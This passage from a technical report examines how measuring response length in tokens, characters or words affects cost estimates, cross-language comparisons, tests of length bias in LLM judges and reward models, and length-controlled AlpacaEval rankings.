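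The calculation assumes that Artificial Analysis counted native tokens. If it had counted everything with one reference tokenizer, the 40% would need no correction. Its methodology page is from a later edition of the Index, but the assumption is fairly safe for June too. The company used the token counts to calculate the cost of each task, so it needed the units that Anthropic bills. A reference tokenizer would also have missed most of the reasoning, because Sonnet 5 leaves out its reasoning text by default.

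The largest unknown is the ratio on reasoning text. At the highest effort setting, reasoning is likely to make up much of the output, and Anthropic shows users only a summary of it, so outsiders cannot count the full reasoning with the older tokenizer. If the reasoning resembles ordinary English prose, the ratio may be near 1.4 and the amount of text may have barely changed. If it consists largely of symbols or calculations, none of Willison's documents is a good guide to the ratio.

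The figure is also a total per task, not the length of a response. Artificial Analysis (2026) obtains it by dividing the output tokens for the whole Index by the number of tasks. In some tests the model works as an agent, taking many turns to write commands and read the results. Sonnet 5 took about three times as many turns as Sonnet 4.6 on two such tests of office work. If its output tokens on those tests also rose by 40%, its average turn was less than half as long as Sonnet 4.6's, even measured in tokens.

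The previous Sonnet release also used many more tokens. In February 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Sonnet 4.6 used 74 million output tokens on the Index, about three times the 25 million of Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* gives the same increase, about 30%, for moving from either model to the new tokenizer, which suggests that the two models count text alike. The tokenizer therefore cannot explain the tripling. A chart of native tokens would show large increases in length for both Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5, but the amount of text grew substantially from 4.5 to 4.6 and only a little, if at all, from 4.6 to 5.

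The uncorrected 40% is the right figure for a customer's bill, because Anthropic charges for every token regardless of how much text it holds. The Decoder's *Claude Sonnet 5 continues Anthropic's pattern of hiding price increases* gives the cost per task as $2.29, compared with about $1.20 for Sonnet 4.6, although both models have the same price per token. A 40% rise in output tokens cannot nearly double the cost on its own, so spending on input must have risen even faster. That fits the larger number of turns, since an agent usually rereads the earlier conversation at each turn.

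### English and Norwegian answers

Counting both Sonnet models' visible text with one reference tokenizer would remove most of the problem, because both write mainly English on these tests. This works less well when the responses are in different languages.

In *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation*, Nguyen, Tieu and colleagues (2026) put 68 questions about ethics, culture, health and social life to five models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a version of Phi-4. They asked each question in English and Norwegian, and requested answers to each version in both languages. After dropping questions that some model had refused, they had 337 answers in each of the four combinations. They measured every answer in words, characters and tokens, using the tokenizer of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for the token counts.

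The table gives the averages for three of the combinations. The paper does not report the character count for Norwegian answers to Norwegian questions.

| Question and answer | Words | Characters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| English question, English answer | 427.8 | 3,072.9 | 614.1 |
| Norwegian question, Norwegian answer | 344.6 | – | 804.3 |
| English question, Norwegian answer | 203.8 | 1,419.6 | 459.9 |

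When the question and the answer were in the same language, the Norwegian answers were 20% shorter than the English ones in words and 31% longer in tokens. The tokenizer averaged 1.44 tokens per word on the English answers and 2.33 on the Norwegian ones. Part of the reason is that Norwegian joins words that English keeps apart, as in *informasjonstetthet* for "information density". Nguyen and colleagues also point to the tokenizer, which splits Norwegian words into more pieces because its vocabulary suits English better.

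Character counts appear to agree with word counts here. The Norwegian answers to English questions averaged 7.0 characters per word and 3.1 characters per token. If the answers to Norwegian questions had similar ratios, they averaged between 2,400 and 2,500 characters, and the English answers were about 1.25 times as long. The English answers also had about 1.6 times as many characters per token (5.0 / 3.1). Because 1.25 lies between 1 and 1.6, the reversal condition then holds even though the same tokenizer counted both sets.

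Another reference tokenizer could restore the order. If it also averaged 5.0 characters per token on the English answers, it would need to average more than about 4.0 on the Norwegian ones. A tokenizer with more Norwegian words in its vocabulary might reach that average.

Limits on response length also affected the results. The three models the team ran on Microsoft's Azure service were limited to 1,000 tokens, which is less text in Norwegian than in English. The team found 110 answers with no closing punctuation, and 58 of them were Norwegian answers to Norwegian questions. Complete answers would have been longer in every unit, so the 20% deficit in words is probably too large and the 31% excess in tokens too small. Some of the 110 may not have been cut off, because Claude accounts for 11 of the 58 even though its limit was 2,000 tokens and its English answers averaged only 171 words.

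Willison's counts of the Universal Declaration show the effect of the reference tokenizer more cleanly, because the English, Spanish and Chinese texts are versions of one document. With the older Claude tokenizer applied to all three texts, the Chinese version has 42% more tokens than the English and 7% fewer than the Spanish. With the newer tokenizer, it has less than 1% more than the English and 29% fewer than the Spanish.

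### Excess length in YapBench

Evaluators can avoid choosing a tokenizer by measuring length in characters. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure in YapBench, a test of how much unnecessary text models add when a short answer is enough. YapBench has 304 English prompts in three categories: unclear or empty messages, factual questions with short answers, and programming requests that can be answered in one line.

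Each prompt comes with a baseline, the shortest answer that the team considered correct, clear and sufficient. For "Who wrote 1984?" it is "George Orwell", with 13 characters. For a request to count the lines in a file, it is a 14-character command. If *B*<sub>i</sub> is the length of the baseline for prompt *i* and *L*<sub>i</sub> is the length of the model's response, the score for that prompt is

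YapScore<sub>i</sub> = max(0, *L*<sub>i</sub> − *B*<sub>i</sub>).

A response shorter than the baseline scores zero, so brevity on one prompt does not offset excess on another. A model's YapIndex is the average of its median scores in the three categories. GPT-3.5 Turbo had medians of 18, 36 and 14 characters, which gives an index of 22.7, the lowest of the 76 models. GPT-5.2 scored 86.8.

The team measures length in characters of the visible answer, excluding hidden reasoning and Markdown characters, the symbols that chat software turns into headings, bold type and lists. The paper does not specify whether a character is a code point, but the definition makes little difference for English answers, apart from the occasional emoji.

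Characters are a better unit than tokens for measuring response length on these prompts, even if a single tokenizer is used for every model. A median excess of 22.7 characters is only about five tokens, so rounding to whole tokens would make the least wordy models harder to tell apart. On the programming requests, some models had a median excess of two characters, which may be a single token or part of one.

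Borisov and colleagues use tokens for a second measure, YapTax, which estimates what the extra text costs. They subtract the baseline's tokens from the response's, multiply by the model's price per output token and report the average for 1,000 prompts. The paper's definition counts the baseline with a fixed tokenizer, but its implementation notes refer to each model's own. This discrepancy should have little effect on the results, because most baselines are only a few tokens long, but the two counts are in the same unit only if the baseline is counted with the model's own tokenizer.

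Two models can have the same YapScore but different YapTax. In a hypothetical example, both models write 400 characters more than the baseline and cost $10 per million output tokens. One tokenizer averages 5.0 characters per token on that text and the other averages 4.0, so the extra text takes 80 tokens from the first model and 100 from the second. The second model's extra text therefore costs 25% more, although the reader gets the same amount of unnecessary text from each.

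YapTax leaves out reasoning tokens, although providers often charge for them. If a model reasons for 2,000 tokens before answering "Jupiter", the answer has no excess text and its YapTax is zero. Zero is sensible for a measure of wordiness, but it understates what the customer pays for a one-word reply.

### Which unit suits which question

The examples so far involve two kinds of question: how much a person has to read and how much a response costs to produce.

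Characters or words are better units than tokens for comparing how long responses take to read, provided that the responses are in the same language. Identical responses take equally long to read, and characters, words and reference tokens all give them equal lengths, while native tokens may not. Reference tokens may also capture some differences in reading time, since rare words take more tokens and probably take longer to read. But the token count also depends on the tokenizer's training corpus and splitting rules, which have nothing to do with the reader.

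Native tokens are the right unit for comparing price because providers charge for them. They are also the natural unit for comparing computation, since a language model normally generates its output one token at a time. Both comparisons also require the price or computation per token, which varies between models. A larger model uses more computation for each token. Opus 4.5 used fewer tokens than GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, but it cost the most to run on the Index, at $1,498, compared with $859 for GPT-5.1 and $1,201 for Gemini 3 Pro.

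Anthropic now lists Sonnet 5's tokens at two thirds of Sonnet 4.6's price. Sonnet 5 typically uses 1.30 times as many tokens for the same text, so the text costs 13% less (1.30 × 2/3 = 0.87). With Willison's ratios, the saving is about 5% for the English Declaration and about 33% for the Chinese one.

Length limits are also counted in native tokens. Anthropic warns that a limit tuned for Sonnet 4.6 may cut off equivalent output from Sonnet 5. If the new tokenizer produces 30% more tokens, the same limit allows about 23% less text. An evaluator who sets the same token limit for every model therefore allows some models more text than others.

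Reading effort is hard to measure for Chinese text. Character counts work for comparing one Chinese response with another, but the Chinese version of a text may have far fewer characters than the English one without being quicker to read. Word counts are little better, since the evaluator must first decide where each word ends. Comparing reading effort across the two languages would require a measure based on parallel texts or actual reading times. Price is easier to compare because the provider's native token count applies to both languages.

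Code complicates length comparisons even within one language. A line of Python inside four nested blocks usually starts with 16 spaces. These add 16 characters but no words, and many tokenizers encode a run of spaces as a single token. Word counts also depend on whether a name such as "total_sales_by_month" is one word or four. For comparing how much code someone must review, lines of code or characters without the indentation are more informative than either standard count. The bill still depends on native tokens, including any used for indentation.

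The measured length of a table depends on whether its formatting is counted. A model usually writes a table in Markdown, with vertical bars between the cells. The row "| Oslo | 12 | 4 |" has 17 characters, but a reader sees only the seven in "Oslo", "12" and "4". YapBench drops Markdown characters, which gives a better estimate of what the reader sees, but the raw text is what the model generated and the customer paid for. Neither length measures reading effort very well, because people often look up one cell and ignore the rest.

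Outside the provider, hidden reasoning can be measured only by the token count the provider reports. The provider returns no text, so nobody else can count the characters or words or run a reference tokenizer on it. An evaluator comparing reading effort can leave hidden reasoning out, because the user does not read it. An evaluator comparing prices needs the reported count. Anthropic bills thinking tokens, its name for reasoning tokens, as output tokens even when it returns no thinking text.

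Token counts for hidden reasoning are hard to compare across models with different tokenizers. Converting the counts to characters with a typical ratio gives only a wide range. For example, if a model reported 3,000 reasoning tokens and its tokenizer averaged between 2.5 and 4.5 characters per token depending on the kind of text, the reasoning could be anywhere from 7,500 to 13,500 characters long. A readable summary from the provider does not help, because its length need not be proportional to that of the reasoning.

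Models can also differ in which text they return as visible output and which as reasoning. When Sonnet 5 works as an agent, the notes it writes between actions are visible text. With Sonnet 5.5, according to the migration guide, notes longer than a sentence or two arrive as thinking blocks, which are empty by default. A count of visible characters would therefore fall after the upgrade even if the model wrote the same notes. To compare the two models, an evaluator would have to request the notes from Sonnet 5.5 or exclude the corresponding text from Sonnet 5.

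## Testing judges and reward models for length bias

Tests for length bias compare a judge's choices, or a reward model's scores, with the lengths of the responses. A poor measure of length can hide a real bias or make one appear where none exists, and some tests are much more affected by this than others.

### The main tests

The simplest test counts how often the judge picks the longer response. In *REPA* (2025), a study of judges on Russian text, GigaChat Lite picked the longer response in up to 57% of pairs, depending on the type of error, while two other models stayed below 40%. Neither figure establishes a bias by itself, because the share also depends on how often the longer response was better and on how the evaluator counts ties.

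Another test takes quality into account by using pairs with a known correct answer, usually the one that human raters preferred. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, define length bias as

LB = accuracy when the correct answer is longer − accuracy when it is shorter.

For example, a judge that is right on 80% of pairs where the longer answer is correct and 65% of pairs where the shorter answer is correct has a measured length bias of 15 percentage points. The gap can also arise because one group of pairs is harder. When the shorter answer is correct, the longer one may contain a subtle error that any judge would often miss.

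When the judge gives scores, an evaluator can calculate their correlation with length. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had nine models answer 596 prompts and then rate all the answers. Longer answers tended to get higher ratings.

A regression estimates how the score changes with length while other factors stay the same. *From Sub-Ability Diagnosis to Human-Aligned Generation* (2025) uses the form

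score = constant + method term + model term + *β*<sub>L</sub> × length + error,

and sets the length term to zero to get adjusted scores. The regression that Spiliopoulou and colleagues fitted also includes human ratings of each answer. Once it did, the association between length and the judges' ratings effectively disappeared.

This suggests that the judges rated longer answers higher mainly because human raters also considered them better. It does not rule out a length bias that judges and raters share. The paper acknowledges that its model assumes humans and judges have the same preferences about length and style.

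An evaluator can also change a response's length directly, by padding it with text that should not improve it or by cutting part of it, and check whether the verdict changes. *Penalizing Length* (2025), a study of translation quality metrics, distinguishes adding correct content from varying the wording while keeping the content the same. Only varying the wording isolates length, because added content may deserve a higher score.

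### What a change of unit does

The table shows the effects of two changes. In the first, every length grows by the same factor, for example when a new reference tokenizer produces 30% more tokens for every response. In the second, the number of characters per token differs between responses, so some lengths change more than others.

| Test | Same factor for every response | Characters per token vary |
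|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs won by the longer response | No change | Closely matched pairs can change order |
| Accuracy gap | No change | Some pairs move from one group to the other |
| Correlation of score with length | No change | Can weaken, strengthen or change sign |
| Regression coefficient on length | Divided by the factor | Can weaken, strengthen or change sign |
| Padding or cutting a response | No change | Same verdicts, but the reported change in length differs |

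The regression coefficient changes because it measures score per unit of length. If a reward model's score rises by 0.10 for every 100 tokens, it rises by 0.077 for every 100 of the new tokenizer's tokens, even though no score has changed. An evaluator who compared the two coefficients might conclude that the bias had fallen by 23%.

Two common adjustments prevent this. One is to take the logarithm of length, which turns a constant factor into a constant term that does not affect the slope. The other is to standardize length. Spiliopoulou and colleagues subtracted the average length of all answers to the same prompt and divided by the standard deviation, so a common factor cancels. They also measured every answer with the same tokenizer, that of BERT, an older Google language model.

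Neither adjustment fully solves the problem with native token counts, because each model then has its own factor. In a regression on log length, the model terms can absorb these factors as long as each model's characters per token are constant. If *r*<sub>m</sub> is the number of characters per token for model *m*, then

*β* ln *C* = *β* ln *T* + *β* ln *r*<sub>m</sub>,

and the last part is the same for all of that model's responses. The length coefficient is then correct, but the model terms now contain a tokenizer effect. In a regression on raw token counts, even the length coefficient can be wrong. The same number of characters per token multiplies the slope for each model, so one slope cannot fit them all.

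Padding experiments are the most robust to the choice of tokenizer because the longer version contains the shorter one plus additional text, so almost any tokenizer will give it more tokens. If an experiment rewrites the response instead, the evaluator still has to check which version is longer.

### An apparent bias with equal lengths

Counting each response with its own model's tokenizer can make a judge appear biased toward length even when all responses are equally long. In a constructed example, models A and B answer 100 prompts, and every answer is 2,000 characters long. Each of A's answers takes 500 tokens with A's tokenizer, 25% more than the 400 that each of B's takes with B's. The judge prefers A's answer in 70 pairs because it is more accurate, but by these token counts it chose the longer answer in all 70.

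A's answer is longer in all 100 pairs when length is measured in native tokens, so the evaluator reports that the longer response wins 70% of the time. The two answers in each pair have the same number of characters, so a test that measured length in characters would have no pairs to count. If the models swapped tokenizers but wrote the same text, the longer response would win 30% of the time, and the same verdicts would look like a bias towards short answers.

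Measured with a reference tokenizer, A's answer would probably be slightly longer in some pairs and slightly shorter in others, because the answers use different words. If A's answer were longer in half of the pairs and these length differences were unrelated to the verdicts, the longer response would win about 50% of the time.

The other tests also fail with native counts:

- **Correlation.** Across the 200 answers, the correlation between winning and native length is 0.40.
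- **Accuracy gap.** Suppose human raters prefer A in 60 pairs and B in 40, and the judge agrees with them on 50 of the 60 and 20 of the 40. Its accuracy is 83% when the correct answer has more native tokens and 50% when it has fewer, a gap of 33 points. The judge does favour A more than the raters do, but length cannot be the reason.
- **Regression.** Without a model term, the regression attributes A's advantage to length. With one, it cannot estimate a length coefficient at all, because knowing the model determines the token count. That failure is useful, since it warns the evaluator that the data cannot separate the two effects.

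A tokenizer difference of 25% is realistic, since Willison's English text took 42% more tokens with Claude Sonnet 5 than with Sonnet 4.6. A judge may also favour one model for reasons unrelated to length or quality. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated their own answers higher than the human scores justified. If such a judge's tokenizer produces more tokens than its competitors' tokenizers do for the same text, native counts will make its preference for its own answers look like a preference for length.

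### How measurement error weakens a length effect

Even with a single reference tokenizer, the number of characters per token varies from text to text. If this variation is unrelated to length and to the verdict, it acts as random measurement error and makes a real length effect look smaller. The derivation below shows how much smaller.

For two responses A and B, let

- *x* = ln(*C*<sub>A</sub> / *C*<sub>B</sub>), the log difference in character length
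- *u* = ln(*r*<sub>B</sub> / *r*<sub>A</sub>), the log difference in characters per token, with the sign reversed.

Since *T* = *C* / *r*, the log difference in tokens is *x* + *u*. Suppose the judge's score difference is *y* = *βx* + *e*, where *e* contains everything unrelated to length, and *u* is independent of both *x* and *e*. A regression of *y* on the token difference then gives the slope

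Cov(*y*, *x* + *u*) / Var(*x* + *u*) = *β* × *σ*<sub>x</sub>² / (*σ*<sub>x</sub>² + *σ*<sub>u</sub>²),

where *σ*<sub>x</sub> and *σ*<sub>u</sub> are the standard deviations of *x* and *u*. The fraction after *β* is the share of the effect that remains. The correlation shrinks less, by the square root of that fraction.

The same variation can also change which response is longer. If *x* and *u* are normally distributed around zero, the share of pairs that change order is arctan(*σ*<sub>u</sub> / *σ*<sub>x</sub>) / π.

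| Spread in log character length | Spread in log characters per token | Slope kept | Correlation kept | Pairs that change order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 96% | 98% | 6% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 80% | 89% | 15% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 50% | 71% | 25% |

A difference of 0.5 means one response is about 1.65 times as long as the other, and a difference of 0.1 means it is about 10% longer. The choice of tokenizer therefore matters little when the paired responses differ greatly in length, but it can halve the estimated length bias when they are closely matched. If a judge picked the longer response in 60% of pairs, whatever the size of the difference, the measured share would be about 59% in the first row and 55% in the last.

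The spread of 0.1 is an example. Roberts and colleagues found that characters per token differed by about 25% between essays and scientific papers, which corresponds to a spread of 0.22. Two plain-prose answers to the same question should usually differ by less than that, while an answer full of numbers and one without any could differ by more.

Evaluators often compare responses of nearly equal length to rule out length as an explanation for the result. *reWordBench* (2025) compares an ordinary reward model with one trained to give more consistent scores, using Llama 3 70B to judge the responses that each reward model leads to. To check that the consistent model was not winning through longer responses, the study repeated the comparison on pairs that differed by no more than three tokens. The consistent model's responses won 58%, 57% and 52% of these comparisons in three settings.

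Responses that differ by three tokens under one tokenizer may differ by more under another. For example, two 300-token responses averaging 4.5 and 4.3 characters per token would have 1,350 and 1,290 characters, a difference of nearly 5%. A remaining length difference of that size is unlikely to explain a win rate of 58%. The small samples are a bigger concern, because each setting had only 100 to 250 pairs. That gives a standard error of roughly 3 to 5 percentage points, so the 52% result is indistinguishable from an even split.

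All of this assumes that characters per token are unrelated to what the judge rewards. If a judge rewards specific numbers, and numbers take many tokens for their length, the answers it prefers will have more tokens even at equal character length. The test then shows a length effect that is partly or entirely a preference for numbers. Measurement error that is correlated with the judge's preferences in this way can create a length effect, whereas independent error can only weaken one on average.

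### Judges with different preferences

The direction of length bias can differ between judges. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five models on 50 pairs of responses, each made by asking Gemini 2.5 Flash to expand an original without adding facts. The originals averaged 64 words and the expansions 178. A judge without length bias was expected to call each pair a tie.

The score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer response minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. It runs from −1 to +1, and ties add nothing to it. The table gives the scores for a simple prompt and for one that asked the judge to reason step by step before giving its verdict.

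| Judge | Simple prompt | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 |

With the simple prompt, Llama and both Gemini models favoured longer responses, GPT-4o was nearly neutral and Claude leaned towards shorter ones. The difference between Llama and Claude is large, but the evidence that Claude prefers short responses is weak. Its score of −0.12 means it chose the shorter response only six more times than the longer one, and with 50 pairs the standard error could be as high as 0.14. With the step-by-step prompt, all five scores were positive. Length bias therefore depends on the prompt as well as the judge, and a result for one prompt may not apply to another.

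Soumik also cut 25 detailed answers from an average of 485 words to 182. With the simple prompt, the judges preferred the complete answer in 88% to 100% of these pairs. A judge that always chose the longer response would score 100%, so this test cannot detect length bias by itself. But it shows that Claude and GPT-4o can favour a longer answer when the extra text is useful, which makes their near-neutral scores on the padded pairs more informative.

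The positive scores are harder to interpret. An explanation that grows from 64 words to 178 may become clearer even without new facts, and a judge may prefer it for that clarity. Soumik acknowledges that the quality of the added text is a possible confounder.

Even in this controlled experiment, it was important to check which response was longer, because some of the intended expansions were shorter than the originals. The longer response came first in 34 pairs and second in 16, but an earlier analysis had treated position as if it indicated length. If a test mislabels 16 of 50 pairs at random, a true score of +0.44 appears as about +0.16, because each mislabelled verdict counts in the wrong direction. The published scores correct this error, but the paper's list of main claims still says that the bias was negative for every model.

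The paper reports average lengths in words but identifies the longer response by token count, and its description of the dataset does not name the tokenizer. The omission probably makes little difference, because a response with nearly three times as many words will be longer under any ordinary tokenizer. The choice of tokenizer could change which response counts as longer only in pairs of almost equal length.

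Formatting is a more serious complication. Soumik gave the judges the same content in Markdown and in plain prose. On the same scale from −1 to +1, four of the five judges favoured Markdown by between 0.40 and 0.76, and GPT-4o favoured it by 0.10. Markdown symbols add characters and usually tokens, so a judge that favours headings and lists can appear to favour length. Leaving those symbols out of the count, as YapBench does, reduces this effect. Some of it remains if models that use more formatting also write more, so a regression needs a separate term for formatting.

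### Length and information

A preference for longer responses may really be a preference for the information in them. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, divide the quality that a judge perceives into two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass.

Desirability covers properties that do not depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language. Information mass is the amount of information in a response, which the team measures by conditional entropy. They measure length in words.

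The experiments used AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions in which a judge compares each answer with a fixed reference answer. A version of GPT-4 wrote the reference answers and acted as the judge. In one test, the team tripled the length of each GPT-4 response without adding information by joining three copies of it. These responses won less than half of their comparisons. Repetition is an obvious flaw, so the judge may still prefer longer answers when the extra length is less conspicuous.

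The team also asked GPT-4 for answers within five ranges of length and compared them with the usual reference answers, which averaged 364 words.

| Requested words | Average words | Information mass | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 364 | 20.7% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 414 | 47.3% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 435 | 62.6% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 447 | 71.2% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 456 | 67.0% |

The win rate rises with length up to about 700 words and then falls. Hu and colleagues attribute the fall to lower desirability, such as poorer consistency in very long answers. A regression with a single length coefficient would not capture this reversal. Counting tokens instead of words would hardly change the pattern, because the average answer in the longest range is more than six times as long as in the shortest.

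The evidence that information explains the preference is less conclusive. Information mass rises by only 26% from the shortest range to the longest, but it rises at every step, as the word count does, so the two predict much the same thing across the first four ranges. Separating their effects would require answers of equal length with different amounts of information, and answers of different lengths with the same information.

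A similar problem affects the paper's test of ten reward models. All ten scored detailed answers above ordinary ones and ordinary answers above concise ones. Hu and colleagues interpret this as length bias, but the detailed answers also contained more information. Padding the ordinary answers without adding content would be a better test.

To reduce the effect of length, the team created AdapAlpaca, which compares each answer with a reference answer whose length falls in the same 200-word range. In one comparison, they tested the open model Tülu 2 before and after direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. For the smallest version, this training increased the average answer from 204 to 283 words. It raised the win rate by 4.7 percentage points on AlpacaEval but by only 3.2 on AdapAlpaca, so matching answer lengths removed about a third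 of the improvement.

The matching is fairly coarse. An answer of 205 words is compared with reference answers that average 355 words, while an answer of 195 words is compared with ones that average 146. Small changes in how a program counts words can therefore change which reference answers an answer is compared with. Matching by tokens would have the same problem at the edges of its ranges, where the tokenizer would determine which range an answer fell into.

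Zou and colleagues provide more direct evidence that length and information are different. They studied judges that compare two answers to a question about an image. GPT-4o rated which answer was more informative without seeing the image, and the team then calculated an accuracy gap for informativeness in the same way as for length. The informativeness gap was larger than the length gap for every judge and benchmark. When they equalized the lengths of the answers on one benchmark, the informativeness gap for GPT-4o as a judge fell from 59.0 to 44.6 percentage points, so it still tended to choose the more informative answer even when that answer was wrong and had no length advantage.

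### Which length matters to an LLM judge

An LLM judge splits each response with its own tokenizer, so the token count from the writer's tokenizer cannot directly influence the verdict. The length that matters could be the judge's own token count, since that is the number of units it processes.

Tokenization can change a model's output for identical text. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) measured how the probability that a model gives to a string of characters changes when the string has its own token. Having its own token made the string about 18 times as probable (a difference of 2.88 in natural log units). This result is only indirect evidence about judges and reward models, and it gives no estimate of length bias, because the probability of producing a string is quite different from a preference between two long responses.

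There are also reasons to doubt that a judge responds more to length in its own tokens than to other measures of length. Characters, words and tokens rise together in ordinary text, so a reward model's training data does little to make it track one over the others. People who label preference data see the text, not its tokens. If the judge is responding to the number of facts or examples, length is not the cause, however it is measured.

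A study of this question should measure both characters and tokens. Tuck and Verma (2025) did so for a different purpose in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*. They tested 39 configurations of Qwen3, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini on 58 word puzzles from the *New York Times*. The models found fewer of the longer words, and the researchers wanted to know whether this was because those words have more characters or more tokens.

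They calculated partial correlations, which measure how strongly two quantities are related after removing what a third can predict. The analysis covered 2,007 words.

| Predictor of success | All 39 configurations | 30 Qwen3 configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Characters, controlling for tokens | −0.446 | −0.399 |
| Tokens, controlling for characters | −0.110 | −0.004 |

For the Qwen3 models, token count added nothing once the team had accounted for character count. A separate check on words of equal length, using all the configurations, found a significant effect of token count only for five- and six-letter words.

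Tuck and Verma used the Qwen3 tokenizer for every model, so the figure of −0.110 should be interpreted with caution. Since the Qwen3 models show almost no token effect, the overall effect must come mainly from Claude and GPT-5-mini, whose own token counts were not in the analysis. The Qwen3 token count may be a proxy for something else, such as how rare a word is. A study of judges should therefore count response tokens with each judge's own tokenizer.

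The same design could test for length bias. Let Δln *C* be the log difference in characters between two responses and Δln *T* the log difference in the judge's own tokens. The judge's preference for the first response would then depend on

*β*<sub>C</sub> Δln *C* + *β*<sub>T</sub> Δln *T*,

together with a measure of quality. Because ln *T* = ln *C* − ln *r*, this equals

(*β*<sub>C</sub> + *β*<sub>T</sub>) Δln *C* − *β*<sub>T</sub> Δln *r*.

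If only characters matter, differences in characters per token have no effect at equal character length. If only the judge's tokens matter, the coefficients on Δln *C* and Δln *r* have the same size and opposite signs.

Estimating the token effect would take many pairs, because characters per token vary less than length does. With the spreads from the first row of the attenuation table, 0.5 for Δln *C* and 0.1 for Δln *r*, a simple linear model fitted to 2,500 verdicts would have a standard error of about 0.02 for the coefficient on Δln *C* and 0.10, five times as large, for the one on Δln *r*. A study could estimate the token effect more precisely by choosing pairs of responses with equal character lengths but very different token counts.

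Such responses would probably also differ in content, for example in how technical they are. Using several judges with different tokenizers would help separate the effects of content and token count. If each judge's choices followed its own token count more closely than the other judges' counts, a shared preference for technical content would be an unlikely explanation.

A limited search of research from 2025 onwards found no study that repeats a length-bias test under several tokenizers. It is therefore unknown whether the token count from the judge's own tokenizer predicts its choices better than the character count or another reference count. Much of this work could use existing data. Spiliopoulou and colleagues' dataset contains 5,364 answers with human and model ratings, and anyone who has it could recount the answers with several tokenizers without paying for new verdicts. Soumik has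 also released individual verdicts, but most of the padded pairs differ too much in length for the choice of tokenizer to matter.

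## Rankings that control for response length

When a judge favours long answers, evaluators can correct its verdicts afterwards. They fit a regression that includes response length, then calculate what each model's score would be if the compared responses were equally long. This length-controlled score depends on how they measure length, so the choice of unit can still change a ranking.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

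The second version of AlpacaEval, the benchmark of 805 instructions, uses GPT-4 Turbo as both the baseline model and the judge. For each instruction, the judge gives a probability that the evaluated model's answer is better than the baseline's, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) added a correction for length, which the benchmark adopted on March 12, 2024, according to the *alpaca eval* documentation on PyPI.

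The method predicts the judge's preference for model *m* over baseline *b* with a logistic regression:

P(judge prefers *m*) = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term),

where logistic(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>). The terms are:

- model: *θ*<sub>m</sub> − *θ*<sub>b</sub>, the general advantage of *m* over *b*
- length: *φ* × tanh((*L*<sub>m</sub> − *L*<sub>b</sub>) / SD), where *L*<sub>m</sub> and *L*<sub>b</sub> are the lengths of the two answers and SD is the standard deviation of their difference
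- instruction: (*ψ*<sub>m</sub> − *ψ*<sub>b</sub>) × *d*<sub>x</sub>, which lets the advantage vary with *d*<sub>x</sub>, the difficulty of instruction *x* for the baseline.

The tanh function keeps the length feature between −1 and 1. A difference of one standard deviation gives 0.76 and a difference of two gives 0.96, so extra length matters less and less.

The calculation has three steps.

1. A joint regression on all the models estimates the difficulty of each instruction.
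2. A separate regression for each model estimates its other coefficients. Adding a new model to the leaderboard therefore leaves the existing scores unchanged.
3. The length term is set to zero, and the remaining terms give a new probability for each instruction. The average of these is the length-controlled win rate.

In a constructed example, a model's answer to one instruction has 2,400 characters and the baseline's has 1,800. The standard deviation is 600, so the length feature is tanh(1), or 0.76. If *φ* is 0.8, the length term is 0.61. Adding a model term of −0.4 and an instruction term of 0.1 gives 0.31, so the model's predicted probability of winning is 58%. Without the length term, the sum is −0.3 and the probability is 43%.

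With this formula, as with an ordinary win rate, a model compared with itself scores 50%, and swapping the model and the baseline turns a score of 60% into 40%.

### How well the correction works

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by asking models for concise answers, ordinary answers and answers with as much detail as possible. A good correction should make each model's three scores more similar. The table gives the lowest and highest score for five of the models.

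| Model | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9–64.3% | 41.9–51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7–24.6% | 23.0–23.7% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 9.4–23.2% | 21.6–33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2–24.4% | 18.2–30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4–12.8% | 15.8–22.0% |

The correction reduced the range of scores from 41 to 10 percentage points for GPT-4 Turbo and almost eliminated it for Mixtral. For Claude 2.1 the range shrank only from 15 to 12 points, and for GPT-3.5 Turbo it grew slightly. The correction looks better in relative terms because it raised these weaker models' scores. Claude 2.1's highest score was 2.7 times its lowest before the correction and 1.7 times after. Some of the remaining difference may be legitimate, since a request for brevity can make a model leave out something useful.

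The correction helped models with short answers. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places on the leaderboard. An open model tuned by the company Snorkel, whose answers were more than twice as long, fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and lost eight places.

The new ranking also agreed better with Chatbot Arena, where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for one. The rank correlation between the two leaderboards rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models, though the evidence for an improvement is suggestive rather than conclusive (p = 0.07). LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) found a correlation of only 0.908 on 20 top models. A lower figure is expected there because models of similar strength are harder to rank.

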